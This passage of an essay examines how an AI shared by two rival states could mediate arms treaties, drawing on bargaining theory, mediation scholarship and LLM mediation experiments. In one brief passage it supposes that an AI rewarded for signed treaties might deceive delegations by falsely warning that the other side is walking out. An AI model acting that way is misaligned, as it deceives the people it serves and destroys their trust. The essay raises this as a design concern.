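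Fearon doesn't think mutual optimism explains war by itself. Following Harsanyi, he argues that fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same probabilities. If their estimates differ, each should suspect that the other knows something they don't, and both could gain by sharing what they know and agreeing on a "consensus military estimate". They often don't, because a state may want to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide its strength so that an enemy can't plan around it. Fearon recognises that leaders may also disagree because war is complicated and they reason about it differently, but he doesn't count this as a fully rational explanation. This kind of disagreement probably fits Critch's theorem best.

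Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, defend the link between optimism and war with a simple model. One state makes a final offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. A generous offer would satisfy either type, while a low offer saves money but leads to war if the opponent is strong. The state makes the low offer if it thinks the probability that its opponent is strong is no higher than

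*k* = (*p*ₕ − *p*ᵥᵥ)/(*p*ₕ − *p*ᵥᵥ + *c*)

where *p*ₕ and *p*ᵥᵥ are the chances that a strong and a weak opponent would win, and *c* is the two states' combined cost of war as a share of what they are fighting over. War happens only if the first state is optimistic enough to make the low offer and the opponent is strong enough to refuse it.

Suppose a strong opponent would win 80% of the time and a weak one 40%, and *c* is 0.2. Then *k* is about 67%, so a state that thinks its opponent is probably strong may still risk the low offer. If better information narrowed the two possibilities to 80% and 70%, *k* would fall to 33%. A shared AI could therefore reduce the risk of war by giving both states a better estimate of how a war would go, without proposing any terms.

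### Should the AI use its own estimate?

The AI could therefore judge every treaty using one set of probabilities for both states. It could get these by averaging the states' own probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues proved that a group must do roughly this if it follows unanimous preferences only where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. With equal weights, the average chance of finding launchers is 50%. The missile bet is then worth 6.5 to A and 3.75 to B, so the AI would choose Y, which is better for both.

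But an average can go wrong even when the two sides agree. Mongin describes an urn of mostly black balls, with a few white ones, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each whether the number of white balls drawn was odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will be 90% sure that the other drew a black one, and will answer "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white balls, which makes the number even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem "complementary ignorance". A shared AI that heard each government's estimate in private could be in the observer's position, and it would need to know the evidence behind the estimates to combine them properly.

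A less precise option is for the AI to use a range of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses an earlier result by Danan and colleagues in which a group may hold several probabilities, as long as each is a weighted average of its members' own. For A and B, the range could run from 10% to 90%. Y is better for both states than no treaty at every probability in that range, but the AI often couldn't say which option is better when the choice is closer.

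An AI that formed its own best estimate from all the evidence could say more, and it wouldn't approve a war merely because both sides expected to win. But the two governments might have to give up a treaty they both preferred because the AI thought at least one of them was mistaken. If the AI put the chance of finding launchers at 50% and recommended Y, A would think it had lost 3.9 compared with the bet, and B would think it had lost almost 1. An estimate that B is probably cheating would also be an accusation, and B would want to know whether the AI had learned this from A's newspapers.

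The governments could test the AI's judgement before relying on it. For a year, it could forecast events that neither of them controls, such as other countries' missile tests, and each government could compare the AI's record with its own analysts' record. A good record would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the AI can detect hidden launchers, since there may never be a way to check its answers about them.

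The AI should probably give A and B the same estimate, with its reasons, and use that estimate when it recommends a treaty. If the two governments still disagree and want to bet, they can write the bet into a joint instruction that defines a violation, names who decides whether one has occurred, and limits the loser's losses. The AI shouldn't make such bets for them by quietly shifting the weight it gives each side. Critch and Russell suggest that stating the bets openly might make contracts more attractive to both sides, and it would at least let each government see what it could lose before signing.

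## How can the AI learn what each state wants if both have reason to mislead it?

If A and B score the treaties honestly, Nash's rule picks package Y, which is worth 7 to A and 5 to B. But the AI learns these scores only from the governments, and either could get a better treaty by lying. Suppose B claims that having no treaty would be worth 4 to it, when it would really be worth 0. Y then seems only 1 better for B than having no treaty, so the AI recommends Z, which is worth 5.5 to B. A could make the same false claim about itself and, without buying any weapons, get the terms it got earlier by building up its forces.

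Fixing the baseline at a past date doesn't solve this, because the date settles which forces count, but each government still reports how much it would value living with them. If both states claim 4, the lies cancel out and the AI picks Y again. Bigger lies can prevent a deal. If A claims 6.5 and B claims 5.3, no package or lottery appears acceptable to both, and the AI reports that no deal is possible, although both states would prefer any of the four packages to no treaty.

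An AI that acts only on joint instructions needs to know what both states have approved, while one that serves their interests has to find out what those interests are. If that second AI's rule is public, each government can work out which false score would benefit it most.

### Making honesty pay

A procedure is *incentive compatible* if each party does best by reporting its information truthfully. The version economists usually apply to bargaining requires this only when the other party is also honest. A stricter version requires it whatever the other party does. Nash's rule fails both tests because B gained by lying while A was honest.

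A more elaborate procedure, such as ten rounds of sealed offers in which some bluffing is expected, can't achieve more than an honest one, meaning one that gives both parties reason to report their true values. This result is called the *revelation principle*, and Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) explain it in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a coordinator could instead ask each party for its true values in confidence, work out how that party would have played the game, and apply the result. Neither party can gain by lying to the coordinator, because the coordinator already does its bluffing for it. To find the limits of all procedures, it is therefore enough to study the honest ones. The argument assumes that the coordinator keeps to the procedure after hearing the reports.

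### The price of honest reports

Myerson and Satterthwaite used this principle to prove that two parties with private information will generally miss some good deals. Suppose A wants to buy from B the right to inspect one closed site. The visit is worth *v* to A and costs B *c*, and each state knows only its own number. The theorem assumes that the two numbers are independent, each could fall anywhere within some range, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that the deal is worthwhile. Both states are risk-neutral and can pay in money. Either can stay out if it expects to lose, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no incentive compatible procedure makes the trade exactly when *v* is greater than *c*.

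Getting both states to report honestly takes outside money. In one scheme, A pays the cost that B reports, and B receives the value that A reports. A's report then affects whether the visit takes place but not what A pays, so A has no reason to understate the visit's value. B likewise has no reason to overstate its cost, because its report doesn't affect what it receives. But if the visit is worth 0.8 to A and costs B 0.3, A pays 0.3, B receives 0.8, and someone else has to provide the other 0.5.

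In the standard example, *v* and *c* are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 on average to make every worthwhile trade happen, which equals the whole average gain from those trades.

Without a subsidy, Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the average gap between *v* and *c*, among the trades that go ahead, has to be at least 1/2. Call the gap *d*. If the parties trade whenever *d* is at least *t*, the average gap is

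*t* + (1 − *t*)/3

Trading at every positive gap makes this 1/3, which is too low. It reaches 1/2 when *t* = 1/4, so the best feasible procedure trades only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. Positive gaps have probability density 1 − *d*, so the expected gains are

ideal: ∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6 ≈ 0.167

best feasible: ∫ from 1/4 to 1 of *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 9/64 ≈ 0.141

The parties miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gains, because the missed trades are the ones that would have gained them the least.

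A simple game reaches this limit. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In one equilibrium, a buyer who values the trade at *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12, and a seller whose cost is *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. Suppose A is the buyer and B is the seller, and a visit is worth 0.6 to A and costs B 0.4. A offers 0.48 and B asks for 0.52, so they don't trade, even though trading would have produced a gain of 0.2.

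An AI could run the honest equivalent of this game, but it would know that the numbers were 0.6 and 0.4 and would have to announce that there was no deal. If it proposed a price of 0.5 instead, both states would accept. But states that expected the AI to do this would misreport their numbers from the start.

### How much of this applies to treaties?

Governments also have private information about what they want, and they can refuse a deal. Outsiders sometimes subsidize an agreement, as the United States did with its aid to Egypt and Israel after their 1979 peace treaty, but A and B can't count on that.

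Other conditions fit less well. Governments often can't or won't settle in money. Their values may not be independent, since an inspection is worth more to A if B has more to hide. A treaty also covers many issues. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, notes that economists have done little work on negotiations over several issues where each side has private information about all of them. Linking missile ceilings to inspections might reduce or increase the loss.

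The theorem also depends on each party thinking the other's value could lie anywhere within a range. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. With a fixed price of 2 that either may refuse, they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. If A and B agree that there are only two or three realistic positions on an issue, a take-it-or-leave-it proposal may work very well.

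Ownership also affects whether states report honestly. Suppose A and B each own half of a monitoring centre, and the state that reports the higher value buys the other half for a third of the value it reported. With the same uniform values, each state does best by reporting honestly, and the centre always goes to the state that values it more. A state that doesn't know whether it will buy or sell has less reason to exaggerate in either direction, which is another reason to agree on the rules early.

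Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that each party already knows its own value, but a ministry may not know what an inspection clause is worth until it has studied several drafts. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who meets the parties separately, helps each work out its value gradually, and proposes terms along the way. Unlike a one-shot procedure, this can always reach an efficient settlement. A shared AI might therefore do better by working with both governments while they are still drafting their briefs. But this opportunity disappears once each government knows what the terms are worth to it, and a foreign ministry with a good adviser of its own may know that before the talks begin.

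### Learning from what states do

If the AI can't trust what governments write, it could learn their goals from what they do. Researchers have modelled this for single users as *assistance games*, in which an AI tries to help a person whose goals it doesn't know and learns them from the person's behaviour. The person wants the AI to learn correctly, so has no reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different goals. It concentrates on a version in which each person demonstrates a way of acting, and the AI then infers everyone's goals and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Since each person cares only about their own payoff, each may give a misleading demonstration.

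Suppose an AI estimates how many missiles each of two states wants from its conduct, then sets a ceiling at the average. B behaves like a state that wants 100 missiles, and A wants 300. The AI sets the ceiling at 200 if A behaves honestly, but at 300, the number A wants, if A behaves as though it wanted 500. Fickinger and colleagues showed that this kind of exaggeration can manipulate a common family of learning methods, and that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration.

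A theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 implies that a better learning method wouldn't remove the problem. If the possible preferences are unrestricted, no money changes hands, and nobody can ever gain by acting strategically, the procedure must be a lottery over rules that each either allow only two possible outcomes or let one participant choose. A coin toss to decide whether A or B picks the treaty would qualify. A would pick X and B would pick W, so A would expect 6.5 and B 3.75, and both would have done better with Y.

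Fickinger and colleagues get round the theorem by making demonstrations matter to the people who give them. In their model, a person chooses a demonstration to maximise

β × (direct payoff from the demonstration) + (payoff from what the AI does afterwards)

where β measures how much the direct payoff counts. They call a procedure *collegial* if people get enough of their reward through their own actions. In the simplest case, everyone acts once and all payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to *M*. A misleading demonstration then costs at least β, while influencing the AI can gain at most *M*. If β is greater than *M*, lying never pays. Smaller costs also help. With three voters choosing among three options by plurality, a third of possible preferences give a voter reason to vote strategically when β is 0, but only a ninth do when β is 1.

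Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people would have faced consequences for such remarks.

States do face costs of this kind. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) contrasts *cheap talk*, which a government can engage in without risk or expense, with costly signals such as mobilising an army, which raises the risk of war and so shows that the government is willing to fight. A government that has guarded a base heavily for twenty years probably cares about it. But the cost of misleading the AI deters a state only if it exceeds what the state could gain from a better treaty, and often it won't. B could post guards at an empty hangar for a few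 million dollars a year and use it to win a concession worth billions. More expensive signals can also be dangerous in themselves, and it would be bad for A to mobilise its army just to show a mediator what it wants.

The AI would be safer relying on budgets and deployments from before the states considered sharing it, because neither government could have designed those to deceive it. The states could also agree that whoever makes a demand must give something up. For example, A could have to host one short-notice visit for each one it requests. This would discourage A from exaggerating how much it needs inspections, but only if A also has something to hide.

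The AI may learn too little even when both states act honestly. If A always pursues X and B always pursues W, the AI never learns that both think fairly well of Y. Fickinger and colleagues note this limit and propose that the AI work with people over many rounds, rewarding them only for choices they haven't made before, so that they reveal their second and third preferences too. A and B could do something similar by testing several inspection schemes for a few months each.

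### Would either state tell a mediator the truth?

Researchers who study mediation between states have asked whether a mediator can learn things that the two sides won't tell each other. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) argues that a mediator usually can't. In a version of the paper's example, states A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and A has a 40% chance of winning a war. War would cost A 0.1. It would cost B either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only B knows which.

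A could demand half the territory, which B would always accept. Or it could demand 0.9, which B would accept only if war is expensive for it. If B refuses, A fights and expects 0.3. The bigger demand is therefore worth

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6

to A, so A makes it, and war follows half the time.

Now a mediator asks B in private how much war would cost. If the mediator passes the answers on, B will claim a low cost even when the cost is high, because that reduces A's demand from 0.9 to 0.5. If the mediator keeps the answers to itself, B can safely be honest, but A learns nothing and still demands 0.9. Fey and Ramsay proved more generally that when states are unsure of each other's costs of fighting, a mediator can produce only outcomes that direct talks could also produce, whatever the mediator wants and however many private meetings it holds. Their proof assumes that the mediator's only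 information comes from the two states, that it can't reward or punish them, and that either state can reject any settlement and fight.

A mediator with its own information can do more. Fey and Ramsay cite Robert Gates's mission during the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, when he shared American intelligence and war-game results with both governments. They also report a study by Burcu Savun in which the predicted chance of success was 40% for mediators with a lot of independent information and 1% for those with none. But Savun measured information by the mediator's embassies, trade and alliances, which also give it influence.

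Fey and Ramsay analyzed 688 disputes and found no significant effect for mediators who only carried information, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one they found for arbitration and conciliation. Even under their theory, a go-between is useful when two governments can't meet openly, as with Israel and the Palestinians before the Oslo Accords.

Fey and Ramsay count information as a mediator's own only if the disputants couldn't obtain it themselves. An AI can read far more than any diplomat, but what it learns from newspapers and satellite images wouldn't count, because both governments could run a similar model on the same material. Data from sensors that only the shared AI can read would qualify, though no sensor would show how long B's leaders would tolerate casualties.

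### Why a mediator who wants peace is not believed

Kydd addresses the main weakness of Fey and Ramsay's mediator by giving the mediator some independent, though imperfect, information about how willing B is to fight. The mediator advises A, which then makes B an offer. If A believes a warning that B will fight, it offers more, and war becomes less likely. A mediator who cares only about preventing war will therefore always say that B will fight, and A, knowing this, will ignore the advice.

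A will believe a warning that B will fight only if it comes from a mediator who partly shares A's preferences, because such a mediator would also have told A if B were bluffing. Kydd contrasts a warning from Alexander Haig in 1982 with one from Viktor Chernomyrdin in 1999. Haig, the American Secretary of State, correctly warned Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, but he sympathised with Britain, and they didn't believe him. Chernomyrdin, the envoy of Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, persuaded Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms.

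Favouring one side doesn't help with every task. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006), a later paper, models mediators who try to convince two parties that they can trust each other. In this model, a mediator biased towards one side is ineffective, and so is one who wants only cooperation. To be effective in a single round, the mediator has to care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it, and not be too averse to conflict.

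An AI built to secure agreement would have nearly the same motive as the mediator whom nobody believes. If its developer had rewarded it for every signed treaty, it might learn to tell each delegation that the other was about to walk out. A delegation that knew about the reward would discount even a true warning. A's own adviser could give that warning more credibly, which is another reason for each state to keep one.

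### When the mediator sometimes gives up

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about mediators who have no information of their own. In its model, each state is either strong or weak, and only that state knows which. The mediator commits in advance to a rule for turning the states' confidential reports into proposals. The rule sometimes requires the mediator to quit, which leads to war.

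Suppose each state has a 60% chance of being strong, and war destroys a fifth of a territory worth 1. A strong state expects 0.7 from fighting a weak one, which expects 0.1. Two equally matched states expect 0.4 each. An even split would suit everyone except a strong state, which expects 0.52 from war if it knows nothing about its opponent. The formulas in the paper give this best rule for the mediator:

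| Reports | What the mediator does |
| --- | --- |
| Both weak | Proposes an even split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.7 for the strong state two-thirds of the time, and an even split otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes an even split four-ninths of the time, and otherwise quits |

A strong state that receives an even split can't tell whether its opponent is weak. It puts the chance at a third, so it expects

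⅓ × 0.7 + ⅔ × 0.4 = 0.5

from war, and has no reason to refuse. A weak state expects 0.42 if it is honest. If it claims to be strong, it gets more from weak opponents but risks a war with strong ones, and again expects 0.42. If the mediator never quit, the same lie would bring it about 0.55. Every weak state would then claim to be strong, and the reports would be worthless.

Under this rule, the chance of war is 20%, compared with 30% in the best equilibrium in which the states tell each other the truth directly. The risk is higher with direct communication because a weak state that admits its weakness to a strong opponent always gets the worse share. This makes lying more tempting, and only a greater risk of war can deter it. Hörner and colleagues also proved that an arbitrator who could enforce its rulings would do no better than the mediator. In this model, A and B therefore lose nothing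 by denying their AI the power to impose terms, as long as it keeps each state's report secret from the other.

In the model, the mediator improves on direct talks when war is very destructive or when the chance that a state is strong is neither very high nor very low. If strong states are rare and war does fairly little damage, mediation and direct talks work equally well.

The three models of conflict differ mainly in what the states are hiding and in what binds the mediator:

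| Model | What a state hides | Mediator's information | Mediator's conduct | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fey and Ramsay | Its cost of fighting | Only what the states say | Any aims and any form of talks | No better than direct talks |
| Kydd (2003) | Its cost of fighting | Its own sources | Says whatever suits its aims | Believed only if it leans towards the listener |
| Hörner and colleagues | Its military strength | Only what the states say | Follows a fixed rule and sometimes quits | Can make war less likely |

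Hörner and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Fey and Ramsay to the kind of secret each paper studies. How much B would suffer in a war affects what B will accept but not what A would gain from fighting, so keeping A uncertain about it doesn't make A more willing to accept a given offer. B's strength does affect A's chances of winning, so a strong A may accept an even split only because it doesn't know that B is weak. Real disputes involve both kinds of secret, but a shared AI would probably be more useful when the states are unsure who would win than when they are unsure how much each would suffer.

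### Could an AI commit itself to quitting?

Hörner and colleagues concede that a mediator who can't commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. Kydd doubts that a mediator who wants to prevent conflict could credibly commit to causing it. In the example, when both states report that they are strong, both would accept an even split, but more than half the time the mediator has to leave without proposing it. A human envoy under press scrutiny would find that very hard.

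An AI could have an advantage here because the two governments could agree on its rule, fix its software version, and prevent either of them from changing it alone. But an AI told simply to secure agreement would keep making proposals as long as any acceptable treaty remained. Neither state would then risk anything by exaggerating, so the AI would learn less about what they wanted and could end up with fewer agreements than an AI that sometimes gave up.

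The states' joint control of the AI weakens its commitment to quit. Once it quits, both would prefer another proposal to a war, so they would have good reason to jointly tell it to resume. If they expect this beforehand, the threat to quit loses most of its force. They could agree to bar the AI from the dispute for six months after it quits, but they could also cancel that agreement together or hire another mediator.

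Few people would want an AI to abandon talks when it knew of a settlement that could prevent a war, even if the rule made war less likely on average. A and B would do better to use such a rule on smaller questions, where failure means a postponed inspection or a year without a new radar agreement. If both states claimed that they couldn't compromise on a question, the AI could refuse to reopen it until the next annual round. The penalty for exaggerating would then be small enough for both governments to tolerate, so they would be more likely to let the AI enforce it.

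## Is a fair procedure enough?

To pursue joint gains, an AI needs honest scores from both states and a rule for weighing them, but A and B have reasons to falsify the scores and dispute the rule. Its designers could avoid both problems by giving it a procedural target. The AI would then run a process both governments had accepted and count whatever they freely agreed to as a success.

### What mediators promise

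Human mediators already work roughly this way and have written down what a fair process requires. For private disputes in the United States, a common guide is the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution's *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005). Its basic principle is *self-determination*, which means that each party makes "a voluntary, uncoerced decision" based on free and informed choices. The principle covers the choice of mediator, the design of the process, the right to leave and the final terms. A mediator may not undermine it to raise the settlement rate, and should not accept a fee that depends on the result. For an AI, the closest equivalent to such a fee would be training that rewarded it for every signed treaty.

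The Model Standards also require impartiality, meaning freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice, and a mediator who can't be impartial has to withdraw. She must not knowingly misrepresent an important fact. She may not reveal to one party, even indirectly, what the other told her in a private session unless the other consents. She has to promote procedural fairness, but the Standards don't require the terms of the agreement to be fair.

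The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) gives similar advice for conflicts between and within states. Consent can come in stages, so A and B might let an AI mediate on missile-test notifications for a year before trusting it with inspections. Either could withdraw its consent later. The mediator should run a balanced process and have no material interest in the outcome.

The United Nations distinguishes impartiality from neutrality, because its mediators usually have to uphold certain universal principles and may need to tell the parties so. A mediator can favor neither A nor B and still object to a treaty that conflicts with international law. A purely procedural AI would have no such principles of its own, so it would depend heavily on the distinction between proposals about process and proposals about substance. The United Nations also draws this distinction, and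 its mediators usually have plenty of room to make proposals about process, while their freedom to make proposals about substance varies.

### One text, many drafts

The *single negotiating text*, or one-text procedure, shows how hard that distinction is to maintain. It usually goes like this:

1. The mediator asks each side separately about its needs and concerns.
2. She writes a complete draft agreement, which belongs to neither side.
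3. Both sides criticise the draft. They don't have to accept anything yet, and in the strict version that *Try the One Text Procedure when negotiating* (2012) describes, they can't edit the text themselves.
4. She revises the draft and asks for criticism again, as many times as necessary.
5. When she can't improve it any further, each side says yes or no to the whole text.

Neither side has to concede anything to its rival, because both are commenting on a document that neither of them wrote. An AI should be well suited to drafting that document, since it can produce a new version in minutes, however harshly the last one was criticized.

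The most famous use of the procedure was at Camp David in 1978, where President Jimmy Carter mediated between Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel. Carter had expected the two leaders to negotiate with each other. Their first conversations went so badly that they didn't meet again until the end, according to Indisputably's *Symposium Book Club*, in which two mediation scholars discuss a history of the summit. Instead, the American team showed drafts to each side and revised them until both sides accepted the twenty-third. Aaron David Miller, an American negotiator at the failed summit of 2000, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2020) that there were more than twenty drafts. An exact count may be impossible, because the delegations worked on two framework documents and the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* describes large gaps in the official record.

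The Americans wrote much of the text. The document list in the U.S. State Department's *Constructing Frameworks for Peace* shows that an assistant secretary of state prepared one draft and Carter himself wrote another, on Sinai. Carter had said a year earlier that the United States was "not just an uninterested intermediary" in the Middle East. He also had political reasons to want a success. His approval rating had fallen to 40% by August 1978, and his advisers hoped the summit would show him in control, although Strieff's *President and Peacemaker* concludes that his main aim was an agreement. According to The Cairo Review's *Witnesses of Peace*, Begin was suspicious because Carter's views on borders and the West Bank were closer to Egypt's. Carter later wrote that Sadat seemed to trust him too much and Begin not enough.

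Carter also set a deadline and threatened both leaders with the loss of their relationship with the United States. David Matz, one of the scholars in the Indisputably discussion, says that Carter used the single text "like a hammer" on whichever side refused to move. The result is hard to call uncoerced, though the peace between Egypt and Israel has lasted. An AI could copy Carter's drafting, but it would have no alliance to withdraw. Camp David is therefore weak evidence that a single text would work without a powerful mediator.

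### How the first draft steers the result

Suppose the AI changes its draft only when neither state would be worse off than under the previous version. All four missile packages are Pareto optimal, so if the AI starts with any of them, it will end with the same one. Both governments could criticise the text for months without either finding a change the other would accept.

The AI could start with a poor draft and improve it, but the starting point would still affect the outcome. If the first draft is worth 6 to A and 2 to B, A will refuse Z, which is worth only 5.5 to it, and Y is the only package that both prefer to the draft. If the first draft is worth 2 to A and 5.2 to B, B will refuse Y, and Z is the only package that both prefer. Either draft might look reasonable, especially since both states would expect to improve on it.

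Real delegations are more flexible than this, because they sometimes accept a worse clause in one draft to get a better one in the next. But the layout of a draft can also steer them, even though the AI would probably describe it as a choice about format. If the AI puts missile ceilings and inspections in separate chapters and the delegations settle one chapter at a time, they will probably split the difference on each and end up near Z. If it presents the two issues together, they are more likely to notice the trade in Y, where each state wins one issue.

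Korhonen, Oretskin and colleagues studied single-text negotiations with a biased mediator and aimed to show that the bias has significant consequences. They suggest that a mediator might be biased for historical, political, professional or personal reasons. An AI could become biased in a less visible way, for example by learning to draft treaties mostly from texts that A's allies wrote.

As a precaution, the governments could run the procedure twice, starting once from each state's opening text. If both runs ended with the same treaty, they could stop worrying about the choice of first draft. Otherwise, they would at least know how much that choice mattered. This would double the delegations' work, though each state's own AI adviser could do a lot of the criticising.

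### Improving a treaty after both states have signed it

The negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed the *post-settlement settlement*, in which a third party suggests improvements to a deal the parties have already negotiated themselves, and the new version takes effect only if both sides accept it. A and B would first negotiate and sign a treaty without the AI. The AI would then interview each government in private, look for changes that would help both, and propose a revised treaty. If either government rejected the revision, the signed treaty would stand. Weiss's *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* describes a simpler version in which the parties just ask each other whether they could improve the deal.

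People should be more willing to tell the truth once they have signed a deal. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, give the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web domain. She hides her deadline until the price is fixed, because the seller could use it to charge more. Afterwards she can safely mention it, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. They also cite an experiment in which suppliers knew which location a buyer preferred for a project. When asked before the auction, 42% of suppliers recommended that location, compared with 94% of winning suppliers afterwards.

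This argument is weaker for rival states, because they will negotiate again. If B admits after signing that its launchers have failing engines, A could still exploit the weakness in the next crisis. The states also have to agree on how to divide the gains from revising the treaty. Suppose they have signed a clumsy treaty worth 5 to A and 4 to B. Y and Z would each be better than this treaty for both states, but A prefers Y and B prefers Z, so each still has a reason to exaggerate how much the signed treaty is worth to it.

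If both exaggerated and the AI gave up, however, they would still have the signed treaty, so they might actually let it do that.

### What happened when an AI tried it

Yang and Nyarko tested this procedure on 344 adults in the United States, recruited online and put into pairs. One person played a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a small-business owner who wanted it. In the control group, each pair kept the deal it had made. In the treatment group, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person confidentially for three minutes and then proposed a replacement deal. It had access to the original deal and the negotiation, but not to either person's private instructions unless that person shared them.

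Both people accepted the AI's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. In nine pairs only one accepted, and in one pair neither did. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 in the treatment group and 4.90 in the control group. People in the treatment group also rated their agreements 0.71 points fairer. These ratings came from the 319 participants who reached an agreement and completed the survey.

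The AI kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. It mostly added terms, such as a payment date and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original deals had contained any terms besides the price. The procedure barely changed the most contested issue, which makes sense because either side could refuse a worse price. A and B should expect the same with missile ceilings. A post-settlement AI might improve the inspection timetable a great deal without moving the ceiling.

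Yang and Nyarko treat acceptance as evidence that the proposals made at least one person better off and neither worse off, but they didn't measure this by scoring the agreements against the participants' interests. The instructions also told people in the treatment group that the AI was looking for "win-win improvements", which may have encouraged them to see them. The control group had no comparable conversation after its deals, so some of the treatment group's extra satisfaction may have come from the attention. The treatment group didn't find its agreements significantly clearer, which is slightly odd because the AI had mostly added practical details.

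Earlier software was much less successful. In one test that Yang and Nyarko describe, 163 pairs had reached agreements that could have been improved for both sides, but only 21 pairs (13%) improved them. The older programs relied on preferences stated before negotiating, and they made the pairs reopen their talks. An AI that asks about preferences afterwards and writes the new deal itself avoids both problems. But the older test counted actual improvements, so its 13% isn't directly comparable with the new study's 87%.

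There is other evidence that parties can accept a result without being satisfied with it. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models to play every role in mediations of 330 real Chinese civil disputes. When all the parties had an accommodating style, putting the other side's interests first, they all accepted the result in 97% of cases, compared with 99% when they had a collaborative style. Yet satisfaction was about 53 out of 100 among the accommodating parties and 61 among the collaborative ones. A model also rated the satisfaction, and its ratings agreed only weakly with those of human experts, who agreed just as weakly with one another. Still, the pattern is plausible for a small state that is used to giving way to a large neighbour, and an AI that judged its success only by whether both states signed would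 miss that state's dissatisfaction.

### An AI told to be neutral

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) put an AI mediator into an ongoing dispute. Each of 164 people played an online seller, and GPT-4o played a buyer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. They argued about a refund, two hostile reviews and possible apologies. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had an untrained person recruited online, and some had no mediator. The AI mediator used a smaller GPT-5 model to decide when to intervene and a larger one to write the messages.

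| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement | Opportunities used to suggest a trade-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 55 | 47% | 38% |
| Human | 50 | 58% | 7% |
| None | 59 | 54% | Not applicable |

The differences in how often talks failed could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.53). In disputes where the two sides had very different priorities, and so more room to trade, pairs with an AI mediator tended to score more combined points than pairs with a human one. The evidence was marginal (*p* = 0.056), and Hale and Gratch left unmediated disputes out of that comparison. Both kinds of mediator could see each side's priorities, whereas A and B would try hard to hide theirs.

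The difference in trade-offs was much clearer. Hale and Gratch had told both the human and AI mediators to let the disputants resolve the matter themselves if possible, and had also told the AI to be neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. The human mediators mostly did let the disputants resolve it, saying, for example, that both sides would have to compromise. The AI proposed complete packages. Someone had to pay for the shipping, and in the two examples that the paper prints, the AI proposed that the buyer pay whenever the buyer returned the jersey for a full refund.

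A treaty has many details like this, such as who pays the inspectors and whose bases they visit first. Hale and Gratch note that their AI may be closer to an *evaluative* mediator, who suggests solutions, than to one who only helps people talk. Professional mediators might have suggested more trade-offs than the untrained volunteers did. Banning such suggestions would be a mistake, because they may have produced the larger joint gains, if those gains are real. But telling the AI to be neutral clearly didn't keep it from getting involved in the substance of the negotiation.

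### Does a mediator answer for an unfair deal?

The American scholars Lawrence Susskind and Joseph Stulberg debated this question in the *Vermont Law Review* in 1981. Susskind, writing about environmental disputes such as where to build a dam, argued that mediators should take responsibility for making agreements as fair and stable as possible, and for protecting people who have a stake in the outcome but no part in the negotiations. Stulberg replied that a mediator who took on these duties would lose the neutrality that makes her useful. If she has her own idea of a fair result, the parties have to bargain with her as well as with each other, and they have less reason to confide in her.

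The Model Standards are closer to Stulberg's view, since they make the mediator responsible for the process and leave the outcome to the parties. The United Nations is closer to Susskind's. It warns mediators not to assume that the parties to a conflict represent the wider public, and asks them to bring in other people's views.

At Camp David, Sadat and Begin both accepted accords that paved the way for their peace treaty, but the Palestinians weren't at the summit. Strieff reports that a growing number of scholars criticise the accords for sacrificing the Palestinians' future to peace between Egypt and Israel, while others think Carter achieved as much as he could. On a purely procedural test, the two leaders' consent is enough. Susskind's test would have required Carter to answer for the effect on the Palestinians, but if he had insisted on more for them, there might have been no agreement.

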